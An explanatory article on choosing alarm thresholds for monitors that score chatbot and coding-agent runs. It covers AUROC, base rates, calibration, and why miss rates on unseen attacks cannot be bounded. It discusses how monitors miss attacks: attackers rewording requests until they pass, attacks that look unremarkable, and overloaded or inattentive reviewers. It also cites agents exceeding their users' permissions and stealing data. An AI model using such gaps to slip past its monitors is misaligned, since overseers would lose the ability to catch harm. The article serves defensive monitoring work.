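# Setting alarm thresholds for AI monitors when future attacks are unsampled

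## Scores, thresholds and alarms

An AI monitor is a system that reads another AI system's inputs or actions and gives them a suspicion score. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or a second system may then examine the case or stop it. Developers put monitors on chatbots, to catch requests for dangerous help, and on agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Someone has to choose the threshold in advance, using cases already collected, and these may not include the kinds of attack that matter most.

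Suppose a company runs a coding agent a million times a day. In each run, the agent takes a series of steps, such as opening a file, running a test or sending a request to a website. A monitor reads the record of the run and returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. If the score exceeds the threshold t, the alarm sounds, and some of those runs go to a reviewer. Nearly all runs are harmless, but a few are attacks. An attack here is any run in which the agent does serious harm, whether because a user steered it toward harm, hidden instructions in a web page hijacked it (a prompt injection), or it went wrong by itself.

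Real monitors differ in more than their thresholds. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by the part of the record it sees, the points at which it gives a score, and its scoring function. The paper's scores run from 1 to 10, and each is the average of several readings by a language model. The scale matters little because only the order of the scores decides which runs lie above t. A score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, need not mean a 90% chance of an attack.

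### Two errors and one curve

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that score above t and so raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of attacks that do not score above t, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising t can only remove false alarms and add misses. For example, the company's monitor might alarm on 10% of harmless runs and detect 80% of attacks at t = 0.5. These rates might fall to 1% and 50% at t = 0.8, and to 0.1% and 20% at t = 0.95.

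The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold t. It runs from the corner where t is so high that nothing triggers an alarm to the corner where t is so low that everything does. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives an example in which a middling threshold accepts 31% of the cases sought and rejects 94.6% of the rest. Changing t only moves a monitor along its curve, so getting more detections at the same false-alarm rate requires a better monitor.

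Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead, in a product that is widely used. A quick first stage wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reasons in writing about whatever the first stage flagged, and the two together wrongly block 0.4% and miss 17%. Adding a stage is different from moving t, but it led to a similar trade-off, with about twenty times fewer false alarms and more than twice as many misses.

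That 17% comes from 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped what its user had allowed, so it amounts to about nine misses. The same two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. A miss rate therefore depends on the set of attacks as well as the monitor, and means very little unless that set is reported with it.

### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually sum up an ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless run, with ties counting half:

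AUROC = P(attack score > harmless score) + ½ P(attack score = harmless score)

A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors before anyone has chosen one, but it is a poor guide to how a monitor performs at the single threshold t in use.

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms uses the leftmost hundredth of the plot, which can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. For example, two monitors, A and B, could both have an AUROC of 0.99. Monitor A scores every attack above 99% of harmless runs but below the top 1%. Monitor B scores 98% of attacks above every harmless run and the remaining 2% no better than chance. With the threshold t set for 1% false alarms, A detects no attacks and B detects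 98% of them.

Monitor A is invented, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a real monitor. An agent read a tool's output containing a prompt injection, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) predicted whether the agent would obey it. Gao ran each case ten times. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

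Some of that gap is due to how the test was set up. The AUROC ranks single attempts, while the alarm figure counts cases of ten attempts. The threshold was also stricter than its nominal 5% false alarm rate, since it raised no false alarms on the test. Still, an operator who knew only the AUROC of 0.92 would have had no warning of the gap.

AUROC and the detection rate at a given threshold can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained another probe, one that predicts refusals, to rank well only where false alarms are few. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This was exploratory, and the same retraining aimed at 5% made detection much worse, so it is not a dependable method.

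Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call AUROC incoherent because it weighs misses against false alarms differently for different classifiers. Someone who ranks two monitors by AUROC therefore judges each by a different weighting without choosing to. A simple remedy is to publish detection rates at stated false-alarm rates, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does at 1%, 5% and 10%.

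### When attacks are rare

Even a 1% false alarm rate may be far too high. Suppose ten of the company's million daily runs are attacks and t is 0.8. The 999,990 harmless runs produce about 10,000 false alarms. The monitor detects half of the ten attacks, which adds five true alarms, so about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

| Threshold t | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Attacks detected, of ten | Real alarms |
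|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 100,000 | 8 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 20% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 500 |

Better detection barely helps. Even if the monitor caught all ten attacks at the same 1% false-alarm rate, only one alarm in a thousand would be real. If it caught five, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to five in a million for half the alarms to be real.

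Computer security researchers have already studied this problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 70% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, 58% are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

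Axelsson worried about how people respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting an alarm once half its warnings are false, though nobody had run such an experiment in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that it was still unclear in the field what a low false-alarm rate means. Medicine has the same problem with rare diseases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that a low false-alarm rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms, and that AUROC does not reveal this burden.

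Benchmarks don't show this because their builders include many attacks. On a test set that is half attacks, the company's same monitor at the same threshold, t = 0.8, would produce alarms that are 98% real. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and instead report detection at a false-alarm rate below 10%. This is the right kind of measure, but at a million runs a day, a false-alarm rate near 10% would mean close to 100,000 false alarms.

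### From steps to runs

So far the monitor has given each run one score. Many monitors score each step instead, and a false-alarm rate per step is very different from one per run.

Suppose each step of a harmless run raises a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others. None of the n steps raises an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the run has at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5%, that probability is 40.1% for 10 steps and 64.2% for 20.

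Steps in one run are seldom independent, because an odd task may look odd at every step. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability of at least one alarm in a run of n steps lies between the per-step rate p and np (or 1, if np is larger). It equals p when the alarms always fall together, so that a run has either none or n of them, and np when no run ever has more than one. For ten steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. As Gao points out, collecting more steps does not narrow the range, because the missing information is how alarms cluster within runs.

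Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the clustering of false alarms in one setting. One agent pressed another to give away a secret over up to 20 rounds, and a probe scored each call to the second agent's model just before the model wrote anything. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control runs would raise an alarm. Runs in which the agent held out had a median of 23 scored calls. If alarms were independent, a run of that length would have a 69% chance of at least one, but only 59% of these runs had one. Clustering lowered the rate a little, but an overseer who stopped the agent at every alarm would still have stopped most of the agents that were behaving well.

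At that threshold the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret. Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of the well-behaved runs triggered an alarm. On the same data, the probe then caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs by the time of the leak. The second result is probably a little too high, because Raghav picked the stricter threshold using the test runs themselves.

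A monitor that scores individual steps can still have a threshold set for whole runs. The run's score is its highest step score, because a run sets off an alarm exactly when that score passes t. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts alarms this way for a monitor that predicts when an agent will fail at its task. The alarm sounds when a step's score first crosses the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm.

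The right unit depends on how disruptive an alarm is. If the 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks in Anthropic's figures applied independently to each of 100 actions, about a third of harmless sessions would include at least one wrongful block. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent try another route after a block, and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at one customer, the software firm Gusto, found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions. That figure includes correct blocks.

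### Alarms and audits

An alarm depends on how a score compares with the threshold t. The decision to audit the case after an alarm is separate and has its own errors. An audit is a thorough review by a person or a stronger system.

Most alarms in large deployments never reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed the boundary of the agent's restricted workspace and went to a second AI model for review. The second model rejected seven of them. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

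People asked to approve a command may not check it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one plainly dangerous command among the routine ones awaiting approval. They refused it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automatic monitor, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. A trained reviewer with enough time to audit each run should do much better than someone clicking through prompts, but 10,000 false alarms a day use up that time. A reviewer who can audit 100 runs a day, and picks them at random from the company's alarms at t = 0.8, will come across a real attack about once in twenty days. Choosing runs better than at random is the problem of dividing an audit budget.

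Alarms have to be very rare when people review them. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that tens of millions of runs over five months produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, which went to human reviewers. That is at most one run in ten thousand, and many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff attack the system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but its miss rate on things no employee noticed is unknown.

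### Calibration

Calibration here means setting t from data. For example, the company could collect 1,000 harmless runs, score them, and set t to the eleventh-highest score. Ten runs then score above t, which meets a false-alarm target, alpha, of 1%. Conformal calibration is a version of this ranking method with a guarantee that holds if future runs resemble the collected ones in the required way.

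When many harmless runs get the same score, there may be no threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, 4% of harmless runs score exactly 7 and another 0.5% score higher. Then t = 7 gives 0.5% false alarms and t = 6 gives at least 4.5%, so no whole-number threshold gives 1%.

The runs must also be new to the monitor, because a trained monitor tends to look better on examples it was trained on. When Raghav set the one-in-twenty threshold on the probe's training runs, the probe raised alarms in 29% of harmless test runs. Huang and colleagues avoid this by training on 70% of their runs and setting thresholds on a separate 10%.

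A company could calibrate to a miss target, beta, the same way: score a set of attacks and set t low enough that only a fraction beta of them score at or below it. Companies have millions of harmless runs to score, but they usually have to get attacks from red-teaming or past incidents. The miss rate measured on those attacks holds for attacks of the same kinds.

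## What can be guaranteed without samples of the attack

A calibration set can lack an attack because it is too small to include a rare case, or because nobody had thought of the attack when the company collected the set. How much the company can say about its miss rate depends on which reason applies.

### Four meanings of "unsampled"

Sometimes the missing attack is a rare draw from a distribution that the company has already sampled. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions and measured the probability that a model would answer each one harmfully. They extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in a small set of requests to the highest in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of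 ten of the true value. The method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. It forecasts harmful answers, but in principle a company could extrapolate the lowest monitor scores of its sampled attacks in the same way.

Future attacks may also come from known attack families in new proportions. Suppose the company's monitor misses 5% of prompt injections and 60% of attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. On a calibration set with equal numbers of each, it misses 32.5%. If 90% of future attacks are split tasks and the rest are prompt injections, it will miss 54.5%. The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the family rates, so it cannot exceed 60% for any mix of the two families, as long as the attacks within each family stay the same.

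That bound no longer holds for a new family of attacks. For example, a company might calibrate its threshold on attacks written in English and then face the same requests translated into Zulu. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) includes Zulu translation among twelve families of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules.

Finally, an attacker may adapt to the monitor. A user who can tell which requests the monitor blocks may keep rewording a request until it goes through. The distribution of such attacks depends on t, so the company can't sample it before setting t. Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt from their misuse forecasts.

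Strictly speaking, an attack is unsampled if the calibration set contains no cases from its distribution. New attack families and attacks chosen in response to the monitor are unsampled in this sense. Rare cases from a sampled distribution are not, nor are new mixes of sampled attacks, where only the proportions have changed.

### Why false alarms are easier to bound than misses

The company can bound the false-alarm rate without any samples of attacks, because it can always collect more harmless runs. If 1,000 random harmless runs raise no alarms, it can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%, since a monitor with that rate would raise no alarms in 1,000 harmless runs only 5% of the time.

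Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described the same asymmetry for statistical tests in general. A test rejects a hypothesis when the data fall in a chosen region. They called the error of rejecting a true hypothesis, which corresponds to a false alarm, "very easy to control". Its probability depends only on the hypothesis under test, so the statistician can shrink the region until that probability is as small as desired. The probability of a miss depends on which alternative hypothesis is true.

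The harmless runs have to resemble real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, one detector falsely flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Recalibrating on real users' prompts improved control of false alarms. It also exposed large gaps between attack families, including some for which a detector had a high AUROC but a low detection rate. More harmless data could correct the false-alarm rate but could not show how many attacks the detector would miss.

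### The argument from its premises

The claim that no data can bound the miss rate on an unsampled attack rests on three premises:

1. No case in the calibration set comes from the future attack distribution.
2. The company assumes nothing that links future attacks to its calibration cases.
3. At least one possible attack scores at or below t.

If every future attack is like one that scores at or below t, the miss rate is 100%. Under these premises, the company can't rule this out, so the worst-case miss rate is 100%. The calibration data are equally consistent with every future attack scoring above t, which would make the miss rate zero. The data therefore don't narrow the range of possible miss rates, and a thousand times as many harmless runs wouldn't either.

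Despite this worst case, the monitor may well detect most new attacks. The company may have good reasons to expect this, but it can't get them from the calibration set alone.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on what "unsampled" means. It is false for rare draws, where the company just has a small sample. It is also false for a new mix of known attack families, because the miss rate on the worst family still bounds the overall miss rate. The premise is true for new families, and almost by definition for attacks chosen in response to the monitor. It can stop being true, because an audit that uncovers a new attack gives the company a sample of it.

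Premise 3 is nearly always true. One exception is when the company worries only about stolen data and its agent can send data out only over the network. A monitor that alarms on every network connection will then catch every theft, but it will also raise a false alarm on every harmless run that uses the network. Most monitors instead score how suspicious or unusual a run looks, and an attack need not look suspicious or unusual.

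Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a related result that holds even for someone who knows the harmless distribution perfectly. A score reduces a long record to one number, so many different records usually share a score. Shifting all the harmless distribution's probability at each score onto a few of the records with that score creates a different distribution of records with exactly the same distribution of scores. The detection rate on this new distribution equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate detects 1% of the records drawn from it.

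The proof doesn't establish that the new distribution contains any attacks, since the relocated probability might all fall on harmless records. Still, real detectors have failed in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe image models, trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, that assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of the kind they were trained on. A detector that flags improbable images then does worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' estimates, which better models might reduce.

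Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike the training data, have studied what sort of link would be enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems but found that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined possible assumptions one at a time for a learner trained only on ordinary cases.

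Assuming that no record could be both harmless and an attack doesn't give the company a guarantee, because any finite sample of harmless runs fits infinitely many boundaries between the two. The company can get one if every attack lies more than a known distance d from every possible harmless run. The monitor can then clear any run within d of a harmless run in the sample and alarm on everything else. It misses no attacks, and its false-alarm rate falls as the sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the harmless runs also lie within a region of limited size, the company can calculate in advance how many it needs to sample.

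Such a gap seems implausible for a coding agent, because the command that deletes a folder is the same whether or not the user wanted it deleted. A monitor that reads only commands would receive identical records of a harmless run and an attack, so no threshold could separate them. Showing the monitor the user's instructions might create a gap in this case, but someone would have to check whether one exists for other kinds of harm.

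### Do attacks resemble one another?

One reply is that attacks have to do harm, so they must have something in common. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes a defence that adjusts parts of a language model so that it refuses harmful requests. After training on plainly worded harmful requests but no jailbreaks, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. The model trained without jailbreaks let through 98.5% of benign requests, although a separate measure of needless refusals was 10.3%.

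*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator. In each run, the researchers left one of four attack families out of the detector's training, then tested it on that family. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms.

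Much of that success is probably because all four families have the same narrow aim. An agent monitor has to cover theft, sabotage and careless destruction, which need not look alike. Even among jailbreaks, coverage can involve trade-offs. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that compare each prompt with a bank of example attacks. When they replaced some of the examples and recalibrated the threshold, detection of individual families changed substantially, and better coverage of one family could mean worse coverage of others. If the detectors were measuring one strong feature common to all attacks, the choice of examples should matter much less.

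So the reply gives the company a reason to expect the monitor to detect some new attacks, and the reason is fairly good where the harm is narrow. To guarantee detection, the company would have to show that every harmful run has the shared feature and that this feature alone raises the score above t.

Using red-team attacks to represent real ones requires assuming that the two are similar. This may be true, especially if the red team studies past incidents, but the calibration set can't confirm it because it contains no future attacks for comparison.

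*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this assumption on image classifiers. The monitors were meant to reject the classifiers' mistakes under nine threats, such as blurred pictures, unfamiliar objects and deliberately altered images. Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary images plus the threat under test. Thresholds tuned on ordinary images plus the other eight threats performed less well. They were worse on one overall measure than thresholds tuned on ordinary images alone, and no better on another.

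Dang and colleagues suggest that such a varied collection spread the scores too widely to give a useful threshold. Their eight substitutes were generic, and they think threats closer to the expected one might work better. A red team that knows the company's agent well comes closer to supplying such threats. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any large, varied set of attacks can replace the missing one.

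### How far scores can separate attacks from harmless runs

Even a complete sample of future attacks might not let the company reach the detection rate it wants. If attacks and harmless runs often get the same scores, no choice of t can separate them well.

Let H(B) be the probability that a harmless run's score falls in a set B, and A(B) the same probability for an attack. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference over all possible sets:

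TV = max |A(B) − H(B)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The scores above t form one such set. For that set, A(B) is the detection rate and H(B) is the false-alarm rate, and their difference can't exceed the largest difference over all sets. Therefore:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the total variation (TV) distance is 0.2, the monitor detects at most 21% of attacks, wherever the company sets the threshold t. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains how to see this limit on an ROC plot. If a line parallel to the diagonal just touches the top of the best possible curve, it meets the vertical axis at a height equal to the TV distance.

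The true detection rate may be well below the limit. Suppose the company's scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Harmless runs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 60% |
| Middle | 15% | 20% |
| High | 5% | 20% |

The total variation distance is 0.2. Alarming on middle and high scores gives 20% false alarms and detects 40% of attacks, which is the limit. Alarming only on high scores gives 5% false alarms and detects 20% of attacks, below the limit of 25%. To get 1% false alarms, the company would have to alarm on a random fifth of the high-scoring runs, which would detect 4% of attacks, below the limit of 21%.

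A better monitor can increase the distance between the scores, but never beyond the distance between the records it reads. Differences among harmless users make the problem worse. Garland (2026) argues this about software that looks for AI-written essays, in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Suppose a university wants at most 1% false alarms for every student, and one student's writing lies at a distance of 0.05 from AI output. The software can then detect at most 6% of AI-written essays. If a tenth of students write that much like an AI, software that detects 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of the essays those students write. Those errors alone produce a false-alarm rate of at least 7.5% across the university. The figures are illustrative, but the company could have the same problem with customers whose job is to test security.

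*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) covers the case where the distance is zero. Suppose the company requires the false-alarm rate to stay at or below alpha even as harmless agents gradually open more files. An attack that changes the scores in exactly the same way is indistinguishable from that harmless change, so any rule that meets the requirement detects the attack with probability at most alpha, no matter how long the company monitors the agents.

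The limit applies to one case at a time, and pooling cases can raise it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves a bound by counting how many of n independent samples fall in the set where the two distributions differ most. If the distance between the distributions is δ for one sample, it is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2) for n samples. With δ = 0.2 and 200 samples, that is about 0.96. All 200 samples must come from the same source, so pooling could expose an account that attacks repeatedly but would not help detect a single attack among a million harmless runs.

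The company can't calculate the limit for an unsampled attack, because the distance depends on how such attacks score. Even with samples, the company couldn't fully determine the distance between whole records. Garland notes that if a classifier sorts equal numbers of two groups with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 60% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.2. But poor accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small, since a better classifier might exist.

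### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Total variation limits what any rule can detect. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best rule for someone who knows both distributions. Let h(x) be the probability that a harmless run produces the record x, and a(x) the probability that an attack does. Among all rules with a false-alarm rate of at most alpha, the rule with the highest detection rate raises an alarm when

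a(x) / h(x) > k

where k is the number that brings the false-alarm rate to alpha. If several records have a ratio of exactly k, the rule may have to alarm on only some of them, chosen at random.

Including a record x in the alarm set adds h(x) to the false alarm rate and a(x) to the detection rate. The company should therefore start with the records that have the highest ratio a(x)/h(x) and stop when the false alarm rate reaches alpha. Swapping any of them for records with a lower ratio would yield fewer detections at the same false alarm rate.

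Suppose three warning signs occur in the company's runs, never more than one per run, and the company allows 1% false alarms:

| Warning sign | Harmless runs | Data theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to an unknown site | 0.5% | 30% | 1% |
| Logging switched off | 0.5% | 20% | 1% |
| Mass deletion of files | 1% | 5% | 60% |

The best rule against theft alarms on uploads and on switched-off logging. It detects 50% of theft but only 2% of sabotage. The best rule against sabotage alarms on mass deletion, and it detects 60% of sabotage but only 5% of theft. Both rules have a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, so the company can't choose between them from harmless runs alone. Neyman and Pearson made the same point with a diagram of four rejection regions, all with the same rate of false rejections. The best region against one alternative was not the best against another.

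Even a perfect model of harmless traffic doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues show that when attacks and harmless cases overlap, a wrong model of the harmless cases can detect a particular attack better than the true one, if its errors happen to bring its scores closer to the ratio a(x)/h(x).

Sometimes a single rule is best against a whole class of attacks. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the data follow a bell curve of known width, and every alternative moves its centre to the right. The best rule is then to reject when the average is high, however far the centre has moved. If the alternatives include moves in both directions, no single rule is best. So knowing which way attacks shift a monitor's scores can be enough to choose the rule.

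Knowing the false alarm rate isn't enough to find the miss rate. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the company sets the threshold t for 1% false alarms. If attacks raise scores by three standard deviations, the monitor misses about 25% of them. If they raise scores by only one, it misses about 91%, with the same rule and the same threshold.

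## Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

Using only harmless runs, the company can set a threshold t and prove that it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below alpha, as long as future harmless runs resemble the collected ones. The proof doesn't require knowing how the monitor computes its scores.

### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for turning a model's scores into decisions with a known error rate. The most widely used version, split conformal, trains the model on one part of the data and sets the threshold on another. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to list the plausible labels for a picture. For a monitor, the steps are:

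1. Collect n harmless runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Set t to the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm on any later run that scores above t.

Suppose the company has 99 harmless runs and allows 5% false alarms. Then k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so t is the 95th lowest score and four of the 99 runs score above it.

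If we add one new harmless run to the 99 and rank all 100 scores from lowest to highest, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, provided no two scores are equal. It scores above t only if at least 95 of the other scores are lower, so it must rank 96th or higher. Five of the 100 ranks meet this condition, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

In general, the new run raises an alarm only if its rank among the n + 1 scores is above k, and the probability of this is

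(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − alpha), this probability is at most alpha. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the probability is less than 1/(n + 1) below alpha. Tied scores can only make false alarms rarer, since a run that scores exactly t raises no alarm.

The 1 in n + 1 counts the new run. Leaving it out makes false alarms slightly more likely. With 1,000 harmless runs and a 1% target, the simple choice is to set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, which gives a new harmless run a chance of 11/1,001, or 1.1%, of raising an alarm. The conformal rule uses the tenth-highest score instead.

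The proof depends on the new run being equally likely to have any rank. This is true if the runs are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the company shuffles a month of harmless runs, calibrates on some and tests on the others, the assumption holds. If it calibrates in January and then updates the agent, the runs in June may score higher as a group, in which case a June run is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

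The proof doesn't depend on how good the monitor is. If the scores were random numbers, t would still give 5% false alarms, and the monitor would detect 5% of attacks. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) shows the same for a system that intervenes when a language model's answer seems to be turning unsafe. Its limit on needless interventions holds no matter how badly the system estimates the danger. A bad estimate leads to a threshold at which the system intervenes less.

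For a monitor that scores every step, the ranking should use each run's highest step score. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies the rank argument this way to robots, using successful attempts as the calibration set. It also describes a threshold that changes during an attempt, for scores that tend to rise or fall with time. This threshold follows the average path of the successful scores, plus a margin set by their spread and a conformal rank. A successful attempt then stays below the threshold throughout with probability of about 1 − alpha.

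### Conformal p-values

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. The conformal p-value also shows how unusual a run's score is among harmless runs:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If two of the 99 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run, p = 3/100. Raising an alarm whenever p is at most alpha gives the same alarms as the threshold t. P-values from different monitors are on the same scale, so the company can use them to compare a score of 7 out of 10 from one monitor with 0.93 from another.

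Attacks are so rare that nearly all runs with p-values as low as 0.03 are harmless, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% chance that the run is harmless.

A different rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the share of alarms that are false, which matters more to a reviewer. For a batch of m runs, it finds the largest j for which at least j runs have p-values of at most qj/m, and raises an alarm on those runs. If the p-values are independent, the share of alarms that are false is at most q on average, counting it as zero when there are no alarms.

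Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to have low scores, every later run looks more unusual than it should. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the procedure still works, as long as the runs are independent and no scores are tied. But the procedure needs a lot of data. To raise ten alarms among a million runs with q at 50%, the company needs ten p-values of at most five in a million. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set must have at least 199,999 runs.

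### An average guarantee and a confident one

The 5% in the example of 99 runs is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The company draws only one set and uses the resulting t on millions of runs. If that set is unlucky, the threshold will be bad for as long as the company uses it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much the true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. For independent runs without ties, it follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. If alpha(n + 1) is a whole number, where alpha is the target rate and n is the number of runs, the distribution has mean alpha and variance alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2). With 99 runs and a 5% target, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. The true rate then has a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and about a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding 10%.

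Conformal risk control keeps the average at or below alpha. Let F(t) be the share of calibration runs that score above t. The rule is to choose the lowest t for which

n/(n + 1) × F(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ alpha

For simple alarms, this method gives the same threshold as the four steps above. With 99 runs and a 5% target, it allows up to four alarms on the calibration set. It also works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never grows as t rises. For example, the company could limit the average fraction of a user's session that false alarms interrupt.

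A company that wants more certainty can require that the true false-alarm rate exceed alpha for at most a small fraction delta of calibration sets, such as 5%. It then needs an upper confidence bound U(t), which the true rate at threshold t exceeds with probability at most delta. The company chooses the lowest t for which U(t) ≤ alpha.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, do this with ranks. Neyman-Pearson classification shares the aim of the Neyman-Pearson lemma but has to work from samples. Their rule sets t to the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is the smallest rank for which

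Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − alpha)^j × alpha^(n − j) ≤ delta

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. Let c be the score that exactly a fraction alpha of all harmless runs exceed. The false-alarm rate is too high only if t is below c, which requires at least k of the n calibration scores to be below c. Each score is below c with probability 1 − alpha, so the sum is the probability that the false-alarm rate is too high.

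For 1,000 independent harmless runs and a 1% target, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Threshold t | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 1% of calibration runs above t | 11th-highest score | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson rank rule, delta = 5% | 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 3% |

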